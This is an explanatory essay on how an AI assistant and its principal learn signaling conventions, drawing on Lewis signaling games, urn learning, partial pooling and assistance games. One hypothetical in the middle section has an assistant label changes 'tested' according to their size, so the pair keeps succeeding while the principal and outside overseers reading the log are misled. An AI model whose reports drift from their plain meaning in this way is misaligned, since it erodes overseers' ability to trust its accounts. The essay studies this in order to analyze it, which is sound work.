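# Whether learned communication conventions between an AI assistant and its principal stay grounded

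## What is a learned convention, and when is it grounded?

A convention is a regularity that people follow because others follow it, when a different one would have worked about as well. Driving on the right is a convention, and so is using the word "cow" for a cow. An AI assistant and its principal, the person it acts for, can also develop conventions. Someone who works with the same assistant every day may find that a one-word reply has come to mean "go ahead", or that a certain label on a summary means the source deserves a full reading, though they never agreed on this explicitly. Such signals get their meaning from having worked before. The convention is grounded when its signals still correspond to the facts that the principal takes them to indicate.

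The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969); *Convention for One* (2026) still describes it as arguably the received view. Lewis was answering W. V. Quine, who doubted that language could rest on convention. Quine argued that conventions are agreements, and that the first agreement would already have needed a language. Lewis replied that conventions need no agreement. For example, the telephone exchange in his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents fell into a pattern in which the original caller rang back while the other person waited. The opposite pattern would have worked almost as well. On Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity in a population of two or more is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others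 do.

### The signaling game

Lewis also supplied the signaling game, the model that most later work on the origin of meaning uses. A sender has information that a receiver lacks, only the receiver can act on it, and both want the same result. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) sets out the smallest version, with two states, two signals and two acts.

Suppose an assistant reviews software changes before its principal accepts them. Half the changes are sound and half are faulty. The state is whether a given change is sound, and only the assistant knows it. The assistant attaches a blue or yellow tag, which is the signal. The principal sees the tag and either accepts the change or sends it back, which is the act. Both parties score 1 if the principal accepts a sound change or sends back a faulty one, and 0 otherwise.

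Each party has four possible rules. The table gives the average payoff for every pairing when the two states are equally likely, using values from *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2009).

| Assistant's rule | Principal accepts on blue, sends back on yellow | Principal sends back on blue, accepts on yellow | Principal always accepts | Principal always sends back |
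|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue if sound, yellow if faulty | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Yellow if sound, blue if faulty | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always blue | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always yellow | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The two pairings that score 1 are signaling systems, in which every state leads to the right act. Once a pair reaches one of them, either party would do strictly worse by changing its rule alone. In the bottom two rows the assistant is pooling, or sending the same tag whatever the state. If the principal also ignores the tag, the pair scores one half, and neither party can raise that score by changing its rule alone.

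Partial pooling needs a third state. Suppose some sound changes touch customer records, and the right act for those is to get a colleague's approval first. The assistant now has three tags. It uses blue for all sound changes, whether or not they touch customer records, and uses yellow and red interchangeably for faulty ones. The principal sends back anything yellow or red, but sometimes accepts a blue change and sometimes seeks approval for it. One tag therefore covers two situations, while the other two tags are both used for the third. The partners still reach the right act two times in three, and they can stay with this code because neither would do better by changing only their own rule.

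The same game describes instruction if the principal and the assistant swap roles. The principal now knows which of two jobs needs doing and sends one of two signals, and the assistant acts on it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a more general form of this game. In each round, a person observes a hidden state, the assistant sees only what the person does, and both receive the same reward. They start with no common language. Unlike a tag, which only carries information, the person's actions also earn reward. The paper treats communication games, which researchers usually study in Lewis's form, as a subclass of assistance games.

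Formally, a report and an instruction look alike. Huttegger's *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (2007) points out that a signal in the simple game refers to a state and an act together. A blue tag can be read as "this is sound" or as "accept this", and nothing in the game favors either reading. Lewis distinguished them by who has to deliberate. A doctor who works out what is wrong and tells the patient what to do is giving a signal-to, while someone who passes on a fact and leaves the decision to the hearer is giving a signal-that. This distinction will matter once the signals are English words.

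### How a pair learns a code, and why success does not identify it

Lewis's players reason about one another's expectations, but learners need not. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) recount in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that the philosopher Brian Skyrms recast the game, replacing rational choice with natural selection or simple learning. Chen describes a learning rule of this kind with urns and balls. The assistant has one urn for sound changes and one for faulty ones, each holding a blue ball and a yellow ball. The principal has one urn for each tag, holding an "accept" ball and a "send back" ball. In every round, the assistant draws from the urn for the current state, the principal draws from the urn for the tag that arrives, and both put their balls back. Each then adds another ball of the kind just drawn, but only if the act was right.

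Suppose the first change is sound, the assistant draws blue and the principal draws "accept". The next time a change is sound, the chance of a blue tag rises from one in two to two in three. Early successes make the same choices more likely, so the pair can end up with a signaling system that no one proposed. A different first draw could have led them to the opposite code. This notion of convention is looser than Lewis's, since it requires only a stable pairing of rules where another pairing would have worked as well, but it is the one that fits software. It also fits people to some extent. Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) found in *David Lewis in the lab* that small groups playing these games quickly developed conventions of signal meaning.

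An outsider can learn little about which code two parties use from their success alone, because another code would have worked as well. If both parties in any signaling system swap the same signals in their rules, every act is still right and, as Huttegger and colleagues note, the payoff is exactly the same. With three states and three signals there are six perfect codes, and with ten of each there are more than 3.6 million. An outsider who knows only that the parties never make a mistake can't tell what a blue signal means without seeing the signals alongside the states or the acts. A code is interpretable if an outsider can recover its content in this or a similar way.

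Even then, the parts of a message may not carry separate meanings as a reader would expect. In one of Chen's games, the sender observes two facts, each with two possible values, and sends a message in two parts. In eight of the perfect codes, each part tracks one fact. The other sixteen don't work this way. In one of them, the same second part stands for different values of the second fact depending on the first part. An outsider who read only the second part would learn nothing about the second fact, although the whole message settles both. Among Chen's simulated learners that reached a perfect code, only about a third reached one whose parts could be read separately. The payoffs don't favor those codes, which make up a third of the perfect codes available.

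### Counting the information in a signal

Mutual information measures how many bits a signal reveals about the state, on average. Write S for the state and M for the signal. Then

I(S;M) = H(S) − H(S|M),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the state beforehand and H(S|M) is the average uncertainty that remains once the signal has arrived. The uncertainty over a set of possibilities is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over their probabilities, so two equally likely states amount to 1 bit. In a signaling system the tag removes all of it and carries 1 bit. A pooling assistant's tag carries 0.

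For a case in between, suppose the assistant tags every sound change blue but also tags half of the faulty ones blue. Three quarters of all changes then get a blue tag. Two thirds of the blue ones are sound, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty, while a yellow tag leaves none. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.92, or 0.69 bits, so the tags carry about 0.31 bits. A principal who accepts on blue and sends back on yellow is still right three times in four. Compared with perfect tagging, the information has fallen by more than two thirds but the success rate by only a quarter, so the success rate can be fairly high even when the tags carry little information.

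With three equally likely states, a perfect code carries 1.58 bits. *Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) gives this as the maximum for games of that size. The partial pooling code for customer records carries only 0.92 bits, because its blue tag is sent two times in three and leaves one bit unresolved each time. Swapping the tags changes none of these figures. Mutual information measures how closely the tags correlate with the states, but not whether blue corresponds to what the principal thinks it does.

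### Tracking a state, guiding an act, matching a reading

"Grounded" could mean that the signal tracks the state, that the receiver acts on the signal, or that the signal tracks what the principal takes it to say (its agreed reading).

A signal can track the state and still do no good. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez mention informative signals that the receiver ignores. A principal who accepts every change regardless of its tag ignores the signal in this way, so the tags carry 1 bit about the state and the acts carry none. (The acts can never carry more information about the state than the tags do, since the principal sees only the tags.) Using the signal is not enough either. In the payoff table, pairs who follow opposite codes score zero. Their tags are perfectly informative and the principal always acts on them, but every act is wrong. Shea and colleagues use a case like this to separate a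 signal's informational content, which stays the same however badly the receiver responds, from functional content, which depends on the signal's part in sustaining a practice that works.

Whether a signal matches its meaning becomes a question mainly when the signals are words, since colored tags have no meaning until the pair gives them one. *Reasoning in Reference Games* treats games in which messages already have a recognized meaning, and gives each message m a denotation ⟦m⟧, the set of states that m conventionally picks out. The payoffs depend only on states and acts, not on the denotation. A code is then grounded to the extent that the sender uses m in the states that belong to ⟦m⟧ and not in others. Lewis wanted something similar for whole languages. On his later view, which *Defining convention* summarizes, a population uses a language when it has a convention of truthfulness and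 trust in that language. He had already remarked in *Convention* that a man who lies in Welsh is using Welsh but violating its convention.

Suppose the assistant labels each change "tested" or "untested", and the principal takes the words in their ordinary sense. But the assistant chooses the label by size, calling small changes "tested" and large ones "untested". Half of the changes are small, and the tests ran on half of the small changes and half of the large ones. The right thing to do happens to be to accept small changes and review large ones by hand, so the principal, who accepts changes labeled "tested" and reviews the rest, is right every time. The label carries 1 bit about size and 0 bits about whether the tests ran. In Lewis's terms, the label works as a signal-to ("accept this"), while the principal reads it as a signal-that ("the tests ran"). The mistake shows up only when the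 principal uses that reading for something else, such as assuring a customer that every accepted change was tested, when only half were.

The example assumes that the right act depends on the size of a change and not at all on whether it was tested. In a real project, some small untested changes would break things, and those failures would push the label back toward its ordinary meaning. But the push would be only as strong as testing's effect on the payoff, which may be small.

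The alarm calls of California ground squirrels show how an observer can misread a code that works for its users. Their two calls fit the urgency of a threat better than the kind of predator, though one seems to mean "hawk" and the other "ground predator". Huttegger cites field observations in which the squirrels gave the "hawk" call for ground predators that were already close, and the "ground" call for hawks that were still far off.

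If the "tested" label was accurate at first but gradually came to indicate size, it has drifted, meaning that its use has moved away from its agreed reading. Kouwenhoven, Verhoef and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Grounded Shared Vocabularies Between Human and Machine*, warn that too much drift causes misunderstandings, but they would welcome some because it could produce a language better suited to people and machines working together. That seems right as long as the principal's reading changes with the use. A principal who has learned that "tested" now means "small" loses nothing, but an outside overseer who reads the log in plain English is still misled, even though the code is grounded for the pair.

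### Two other senses of "grounding"

The symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990, is how a system's symbols could be meaningful in themselves, and not just to the people who interpret them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) retells Harnad's illustration of a Chinese dictionary, in which a system that can only look up symbols finds only more symbols. A common answer, which *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats, is that many words get their meaning from experience of the world. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) separates several problems that go by this name, and objects that a robot's "communicative success" is success only by a standard its programmers supplied. That objection may be right, but the question about conventions remains either way, because a thermometer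 tracks temperature without understanding anything, and a machine with rich experience of the world could still label small changes "tested" whether or not it had tested them.

In the psychology of conversation, grounding is something speakers do together. According to Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, any joint activity requires common ground, the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners have to keep updating. Clark and Krych (2004) say that partners ground a remark by reaching the mutual belief that they have understood it well enough for current purposes. Both partners can believe this and still be mistaken about what the words correspond to. The standard also depends on the purpose. An understanding of "tested" that is good enough for deciding which changes to accept is not good enough for the assurance to the customer.

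## When do learners with the same goal end up merging different situations?

Two learners with exactly the same goal can still settle on a code that uses one signal for two situations. This almost never happens when there are only two situations and they are equally likely. It sometimes happens with three, and it becomes more common as the number of situations grows or as some of them become rare. Whether the learners later abandon such a code depends mostly on how they respond to failure and how much of their past experience they retain.

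### Why neither party can repair a merged code alone

Take the customer-records code again. Blue covers both ordinary changes and records changes (sound ones that touch customer records), while yellow and red both stand for faulty changes. Say that the assistant tags faulty changes yellow with probability x and red otherwise, and that on blue the principal accepts with probability y and seeks approval otherwise. Ordinary changes then get the right act with probability y, records changes with probability 1 − y, and faulty changes always, so the average payoff is

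⅓ [y + (1 − y) + 1] = ⅔.

The score does not depend on x or y, so every code in the square with x along one side and y along the other scores two thirds. Each of these codes also carries 0.92 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for a full code.

Signaling systems are strict equilibria, meaning that any change by one party alone makes that party worse off. A code on this square is not strict, because the assistant can use more yellow and less red, or the principal can accept more often on blue, without lowering the payoff. Even so, the pair cannot easily slide from here into a full code, because the changes that would separate the two kinds of sound change do lower the payoff when one party makes them alone. Suppose x and y are both one half, and the assistant starts tagging records changes red. The principal still sends back anything red, so records changes now always fail, where half of them used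 to succeed. The payoff falls to (1 + y)/3, which is one half. If instead the principal starts seeking approval on red, the faulty changes tagged red go wrong, and the payoff falls to (1 + x)/3, also one half. If both made their change at once and the assistant used only yellow for faulty changes, records changes and faulty changes would always get the right act. The code would then be perfect if the principal also accepted on every blue tag.

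At the corners of the square, the assistant and principal can move to a perfect code without loss along the way. Let x and y both equal 1, so that the assistant never uses red and the principal always accepts on blue. Records changes already fail every time, so the assistant loses nothing by tagging them red. The principal never sees a red tag, and so loses nothing by deciding to seek approval if one arrives. Once both have made these changes, the code is perfect. Each of the other three corners also has an unused tag and an act that the principal never performs, and the two can reach a perfect code from any of them.

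Every point on the square is equally good, so payoffs don't push a pair along it, but chance can. A run of luck with yellow may lead the assistant to stop using red. The principal's response to red can then drift, because it is never used. If it drifts far enough toward seeking approval that red would get records changes right more often than blue does, the assistant gains by using red for them. So the pair may leave the square from a point on an edge, before reaching a corner, but this isn't guaranteed.

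### How often populations get stuck

Huttegger and colleagues measured how often learners end up on the square. They modeled a large population of senders and a large population of receivers who meet at random, and in which more successful rules spread by reproduction or imitation. The share xᵢ of senders who use rule Sᵢ changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [W(Sᵢ) − W(S)],

where W(Sᵢ) is the average payoff of that rule and W(S) is the average over all senders. A matching equation covers the receivers. This is the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in games.

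With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a signaling system. The average payoff never falls, so the populations always settle, and signaling systems are the only stable outcomes. Suppose, for example, that everyone is pooling and scoring one half, and a few senders and receivers who share a perfect code join them. The newcomers score one half with everyone else and 1 with each other, so their code spreads.

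With three states, about 4.7% of randomly chosen starting points led to partial pooling. Each of these runs stopped at a different point, so the populations might still have been moving too slowly to see. Huttegger and colleagues analyzed a reduced game with six rules on each side and found that populations do stop at such points, which form a square. Small departures from the interior of the square die away, because anyone who tries a separating rule does worse than the rest. Huttegger (2007) and Pawlowitsch (2008) proved by different methods that this also holds in the full game and in every larger game with equally likely states.

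Learners can still get trapped at an equilibrium that they don't reach reliably, so more recent work on learning algorithms doesn't remove this worry. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) finds that standard online learning algorithms reliably converge to strict equilibria but not to non-strict ones. It also proves that only strict equilibria are variationally stable, which means roughly that nearby learning steps point back toward them. The square is consistent with these results, since more than 95% of starting points lead somewhere else.

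A little random experimentation can move a population away from a merged code. Huttegger and colleagues let 1% of each new generation adopt a rule at random. In the reduced game, the square collapsed to a single unstable point near its center. In simulations with mutation rates of 1% and 0.1%, the populations always ended close to a signaling system. They had no proof for the full game, and the escape is slow. At the reported growth rate of about 0.003, a small departure from the merged code takes about 230 units of model time to double. Without mutation, a departure at the center of the square halves in about four units.

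They also simulated populations of fixed size, in which rules can die out by chance. The table gives the share of three-state runs that reached a signaling system or, where mutation ruled out a perfect code, came close to one.

| Senders and receivers (each) | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.4% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 41.4% | 62.9% | 79.5% |

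Mutation helped most in small populations, but it also lowered the average payoff in successful runs, because some members were always trying a rule that didn't fit the code. That average was about 0.98 with 1% mutation and about 0.90 with 5%.

### Learning from one shared history

The urn model describes one assistant and one principal more closely than a population model does, because the two learn from their own record. With three kinds of change and three tags, each urn starts with three different balls, and the pair at first gets a third of all changes right.

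Suppose an ordinary change arrives first and a blue tag leads to the right act. After the assistant and the principal each add a ball, half the balls in the assistant's urn for ordinary changes are blue, and half the balls in the principal's blue urn read "accept". The next ordinary change gets the right act through blue with probability ½ × ½ and through yellow or red with probability ½ × ⅓, for a total of 5/12, up from 4/12. The success rate for a records change falls from 12/36 to 11/36, because a blue tag is now less likely to produce "seek approval". The rate for a faulty change falls by the same amount. The average success rate over all three rises from 36/108 to 37/108.

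So each success makes its tag a little worse for the other kinds of change, which nudges them toward other tags. This effect separates situations in the urn model, but only weakly. If records changes happen to succeed on blue a few times early on, both kinds of sound change build up blue balls together.

For two equally likely states, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, proved that the weak force is enough. With probability 1, the proportion of successes approaches 100%, and from equal urns the pair is equally likely to arrive at either of the two perfect codes. The proof follows the makeup of the assistant's urns. Let a and b be the blue and yellow balls in the "sound" urn, each as a share of all the assistant's balls, and let c and d be the blue and yellow balls in the "faulty" urn. Define

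Q = ad − bc.

Q is zero when the two urns hold blue and yellow in the same ratio, in which case the tag says nothing about the change. The chance of success on the next round works out as

½ + Q² / 2D, where D = (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d).

This is at least one half, and it reaches 1 in a perfect code, where Q is ¼ or −¼. On average, learning moves Q further from zero, whether Q is positive or negative. The random draws keep moving the pair off the points where Q is exactly zero, so it can't settle there. The hardest part of the proof is ruling out the remaining possibility, that a state or a tag fades from the record altogether.

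Argiento and colleagues did not resolve the three-state game. Their simulations sometimes seemed to end in partial pooling, but urn learning slows down as balls accumulate, so they were not sure that the merged codes were final. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, settled the question for any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. They showed that the expected payoff rises on average and therefore levels off, though not always at its maximum. They call a state with several signals a synonym and a signal that covers several states an informational bottleneck. Urn learners have a positive probability of ending in any code that uses every signal and every state, provided no link between a state and a signal belongs to both a synonym and a bottleneck. The customer-records code meets this condition because, although blue covers several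 states and faulty changes have several signals, no link is part of both.

Each of these codes divides into groups, where a group is either one signal with all the states that share it or one state with all its signals. The success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of states. The customer-records code has two groups and three states, so it succeeds two thirds of the time. With eight states, a code could in principle use one signal for seven of them and seven signals for the eighth. That code has two groups, so it would succeed only a quarter of the time, and by the theorem of Hu and colleagues, urn learners have some chance of getting stuck with it.

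In practice, learners do better than that. *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett, 2006) showed that urn learners can end up pooling when there are more than two states. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) reports the failure rates from 1,000 runs of a million plays each. About 9.6% of runs fell short of a full code with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. The failed runs approached a success rate of two thirds with three states and three quarters with four, which is what a single merged pair would produce. With eight states, 54.8% of runs finished between three quarters and seven eighths, the range a run with one merged pair passes through as it approaches seven eighths from below. None finished under one half. Barrett and Zollman call this curious and have no full explanation for it.

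When there are many situations, the typical failure is therefore a code that merges one pair and distinguishes the rest. With eight equally likely situations, such a code still succeeds 87.5% of the time and carries 2.75 of a possible 3 bits of information. Anyone who looked only at those averages would have little reason to suspect that the code never distinguishes two of the situations from each other.

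### Why rare situations are the likeliest to disappear

All these results assume the states are equally common. When they are not, even two states can end up merged. Suppose three quarters of all changes are sound, and the assistant still picks blue or yellow at random. A principal who ignores the tags and accepts everything is right three times in four. One who starts accepting on blue and sending back on yellow is right only half the time, since the tags don't mean anything yet. If sound and faulty changes were equally common, both principals would be right half the time, so starting to use the tags would not make a principal less accurate.

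In simulations by Argiento and colleagues where one of two states was more common, urn learners could end up with the receiver ignoring the signal and always choosing the act that suits that state. Huttegger and colleagues note that complete pooling can also become stable in the replicator dynamics. Basic urn learning adds to the problem because learners don't adjust after a failure. Barrett and Zollman point out that a pair that succeeds often enough by assuming the common state may strengthen several signals for it, and the learning rule then does nothing to correct this.

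*Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (Shearer, 2025) gives a related reason why rare states are much more likely than common ones to end up sharing a signal: merging them lowers the payoff very little. Suppose 80% of changes are ordinary, 10% touch customer records and 10% are faulty. If blue covers both ordinary and records changes, and the principal always accepts on blue, the pair is still right 90% of the time, but the tags carry only 0.47 of the 0.92 bits that a full code would carry. The principal mishandles every records change, but this barely lowers the payoff that drives the learning, which is a weakness in a channel that exists partly to report rare faults.

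### What gets learners out

The merged code lasts because past success keeps reinforcing it, and most remedies that researchers have tried weaken this effect. One is to punish failure. In a variant that Barrett and Zollman describe, a success adds two balls to each urn involved and a failure removes one. With eight states, the share of runs in the top band of success rates, where full codes lie, rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. This may be because punishment increases the advantage of reliable tags. When a tag covers two equally common states, the learners succeed about half the time they use it. Under the basic rule, that tag gains half a ball per use on average, while a tag that always works gains one. With punishment, the two-state tag still gains half a ball, but the reliable tag gains two. A tag that covers three states gains nothing on average, and one that covers four loses balls.

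Forgetting also helps. Barrett and Zollman tested a learning model from psychology in which the learner compares payoffs with what it has come to expect, and old experience fades. They ran it on three states that occur 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, a case that is hard for urn learners, and varied how much accumulated experience fades at each update.

| Experience lost per update | Runs with under 93% success | Average success | Best run |
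|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36.4% | 94.4% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 0% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 0% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| 30% | 0% | 93.7% | 93.8% |

When learners forgot very little, more than a third of runs got stuck. At a forgetting rate of 1%, none got stuck, but none reached a perfect code either, because the learners kept losing some of the evidence for the good code along with the evidence for the bad one. Forgetting doesn't always have this effect. In another model from the same study, learners average each new payoff into their record and then favor whatever has the best record. Even when the latest payoff made up 99% of the record, all 1,000 runs with three equally likely states reached a nearly perfect code, provided that the learners responded sharply enough to differences in payoff. When they responded only weakly, no run did.

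The extreme case is a rule called win-stay/lose-randomize. For each kind of change, the assistant remembers only the last tag it used. It keeps that tag if the principal's act was right and otherwise picks one at random. The principal chooses an act for each tag in the same way. Barrett and Zollman proved that this pair reaches a perfect code with probability 1, for any number of kinds of change and however unequal their frequencies, as long as there are as many tags and acts as kinds of change. Any imperfect code fails for at least one kind of change, and some possible sequence of failures and lucky picks leads from it to a perfect code. The pair then keeps that code because it never fails.

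This works because neither party randomizes. An urn learner can draw "accept" on some blue tags and "seek approval" on others, so both kinds of sound change succeed half the time and keep being rewarded. A principal with a single fixed response to blue gets one kind wrong every time. But not randomizing also makes the rule fragile. One misread tag causes a failure, both parties change something that was working, and the new mismatch causes more failures.

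### The rule that people seem to use

People appear to use a steadier version, called win-stay/lose-shift with inertia. Calvin Cochran and Jeffrey Barrett had human subjects play signaling games, and *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) reports that this rule explains the subjects' behavior well. A player keeps a response until it has failed a certain number of times in a row, a number called the player's inertia, and then switches to a different one.

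In the customer-records example, suppose both parties have an inertia of 3 and the principal always accepts on blue. Ordinary changes succeed, and each success resets the principal's count of failures for blue. Records changes fail, and the assistant counts those failures separately, so nothing resets its count. Unless three records changes arrive in a row, the assistant reaches its limit first and moves records changes to another tag, while the working link between ordinary changes, blue and "accept" stays in place. The principal may still need to change its response to the new tag, which can take several more attempts.

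The paper proves that pairs using this rule reach a perfect code with probability 1 in every game with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, with one exception. If there are only two of each and both players have an inertia of 1, they can get caught in a loop in which both switch after every failure. Of the 16 possible starting pairs of rules, two are already perfect and the other 14 never become so. The loop breaks if one player has a higher inertia.

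Some inertia also speeds up learning. In simulations, learning was fastest with an inertia of about 3 for two states, 6 for five and 8 for ten. With too little inertia, players broke working links, and with too much, they held on to failing ones. Pairs with different inertias usually learned faster than pairs with equal ones. With five states, a sender with an inertia of 5 and a receiver with an inertia of 7 did better than any tested pair with equal inertias.

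Inertia also protects a finished code against noise. If random errors spoil 1% of rounds independently, a player with an inertia of 1 abandons a good response about once in every hundred uses. A player with an inertia of 3 abandons it only after three errors in a row, which is roughly a one-in-a-million event. Three errors in a row will happen eventually, but a code could last a long time before they do.

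The rule does badly when there are too few signals. With three states and only two signals, communication always fails in some state, so the players never stop switching. Urn learners in the same game settle on a code that succeeds two times in three, which is the best available. A person and an assistant using this rule with two labels for three situations might therefore never settle on a code.

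When Cochran and Barrett's subjects switched responses, they tended to choose new ones that kept different states on different signals, as a full code requires, rather than choosing at random. The simulations omit this preference, so they may understate how quickly people can separate two situations once they notice a problem.

### Learning with a built-in bias against ambiguity

The learning rule itself can also favor keeping situations apart. In the standard model, the assistant consults only the urn for the change in front of it. If that urn favors blue, the assistant will tend to use blue even if blue already serves another purpose. In Shearer's model, the assistant instead has one urn for each tag, and the balls in it record the kinds of change for which that tag has worked. When a records change arrives, the assistant goes through the tags in a fixed order, draws a ball from each tag's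 urn, and uses the first tag whose ball reads "records". If none does, it sends nothing. The principal goes through the possible acts in the same way.

If x₁ is the proportion of "records" balls in the blue urn and x₂ the proportion in the yellow urn, the assistant tags a records change blue with probability x₁ and yellow with probability (1 − x₁)x₂. Every success with an ordinary change adds an "ordinary" ball to the blue urn and so lowers x₁. As blue comes to stand for ordinary changes, the assistant uses it less often for records changes. If the assistant had only one tag, it would learn to put that tag on every change with standard urns. Shearer's learner would come to use the tag for only one kind of change and leave the rest untagged, so a new tag would have an obvious use.

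Shearer states that this model converges to a full code with probability 1 for any number of states, provided there are as many signals as states and every state has a frequency above zero. The published proof is narrower, since it assumes that the learning settles down and shows that it must then settle on a full code. The proof is written out for two states, with a remark that the same argument, with many more terms, covers the rest. The simulations are consistent with the broader claim. In one set of 10,000 runs with five states, the rarest of which came up about 1.3% of the time, 99.1% of runs ended with a success rate above 99.9%. That took ten million messages, though, and the rarest states were the slowest to learn.

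Spike, Stadler and colleagues (2017), in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, compared several models of this kind in a common framework and concluded that learners need three things: a way to create and pass on information about what a signal refers to, a bias against ambiguity, and some loss of information. Most of the remedies above fit this. Punishment works against signals that serve several states, and the win-stay rules discard almost all information. Shearer's learner is a harder case, because it never removes a ball. If the general convergence result holds, a strong enough bias against ambiguity may make forgetting unnecessary.

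### What a real pair may not have

The theorems describe long-run behavior, which a person and an assistant may never reach. Barrett's runs lasted a million plays. Even with the quick rule that people seem to use, learners facing ten states took about 6,000 plays to reach a 90% success rate. A principal who handles twenty changes a day would need most of a year to get through that many. After a few hundred exchanges, a pair that would eventually reach a perfect code could still be merging several situations.

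A real assistant and principal already share a language, which gives them a much better start than the learners in these models, and they can simply agree on a code, which those learners cannot do. The percentages of failed runs come from learners that begin with arbitrary rules or untouched urns, so they are not estimates of how often a real pair would get stuck. But ordinary words can start a pair off with situations already merged. If the assistant says "fine" about every change that is sound and the principal accepts whatever it calls fine, they are using the equivalent of the corner code, where changes to customer records go wrong every time. This is the easiest kind of merged code to leave, because English has plenty of unused words. Once either of them notices that something is wrong, the assistant can say "fine, but it touches customer records" and lose nothing by it.

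In the models, both players learn after every round whether the act was right. In real work, a mistake may stay hidden for months. Suppose the pair notices only one in ten of the records changes that go through without approval. If the three kinds of change are equally common, the merged code appears to succeed about 97% of the time but really succeeds 67% of the time, so punishment seldom applies. Inertia, which protects a good code from noise, also makes a merged code harder to correct if both parties count an unnoticed mistake as a success. An assistant with an inertia of 3 has to see three failures in a row before it switches its tag for records changes, and the pair will notice all of any given three only one time in a thousand.

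The assistant may be in an even weaker position than the players in these games, who both receive the same payoff and can see it. In practice, the principal may be the only one who knows whether an act was right, and the assistant learns only what the principal's words and behavior reveal.

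## How can a person and an assistant learn a code when only the person knows the goal?

A person and an assistant can learn a code even though only the person knows the goal, because the person's actions are evidence of what they want. The quality of the code depends on how many goals there are and how many different actions the person can take. In some easier cases, a single action reveals the goal, but in the hardest cases, no practical method can guarantee more than about 63% of the reward that the best code would achieve.

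### Actions that earn reward and carry information

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave assistance games their standard form, in which both parties share one payoff but only the person knows what it depends on. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their behavior, assuming they act as they would alone. In an assistance game, the person knows that the assistant is learning, and the assistant's later actions will earn reward for both, so the person has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn.

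In a one-step game, the person knows the goal θ and takes an action a, the assistant responds with b, and both receive the reward r(a, b; θ). If the reward doesn't depend on a, the person's action is purely a signal, and the game is a Lewis signaling game with θ as the state. If it does depend on a, the person may have to choose between the action with the highest immediate reward and the one that gives the assistant the most information about θ.

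Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person makes two items in any mix, and a robot that has seen them then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly ½. If θ is 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, which is 0.02 less. But if the robot copies the person's choice on a larger scale, two staples lead to 90 staples, worth 45.9, while one of each leads to 50 of each, worth 50. Counting both the person's items and the robot's, two staples lead to a total value of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips to 92θ, and one of each to 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

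A robot that assumed people always maximize their immediate reward would conclude, on seeing one of each, that θ was exactly ½. It would still make the right supplies, so the outcome wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The same study simulated 500 sets of preferences in a navigation task, where a robot had to learn which places were valuable from a route that the person steered. The robot did better on every measure when the route was chosen to teach it than when the route was chosen to collect the most reward. A person steering for reward went straight to the best place and stayed there, which taught the robot little about anywhere else. These calculations assume that the person and the robot can coordinate perfectly before the person learns the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how separate learners would arrive at the same pair of rules when several pairs are equally good.

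### Four goals and two signals

Suppose a principal gives an assistant software changes and wants one thing checked each time. That is layout 20% of the time, speed 30%, security 30% and licensing 20%. The principal can send only two signals, one ping or two, so some goals have to share a signal.

How much sharing a signal between requests lowers the success rate depends on what the assistant can do. If it has time for only one check, the best code handles requests about speed and security and succeeds 60% of the time. Requests about layout and licensing always fail, whichever signal the principal uses for them. Suppose instead the assistant can run one of three bundles of checks.

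| Bundle | What it checks | Share of requests it would satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Layout and speed | 50% |
| Server | Speed and security | 60% |
| Release | Security and licensing | 50% |

The best code uses one ping for layout or speed, which the assistant answers with the display bundle, and two pings for security or licensing, which it answers with the release bundle. This code never fails at the task, although the pings resolve only 1 of the 1.97 bits of uncertainty about what the principal wanted. Because security and licensing share a signal, the log would not show how often the principal worried about licensing.

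A pair could easily fail to find this code. The server bundle is the best single response, so a pair that builds its code one signal at a time will start with it. Either of the other bundles then adds only 20%, for a total of 80%.

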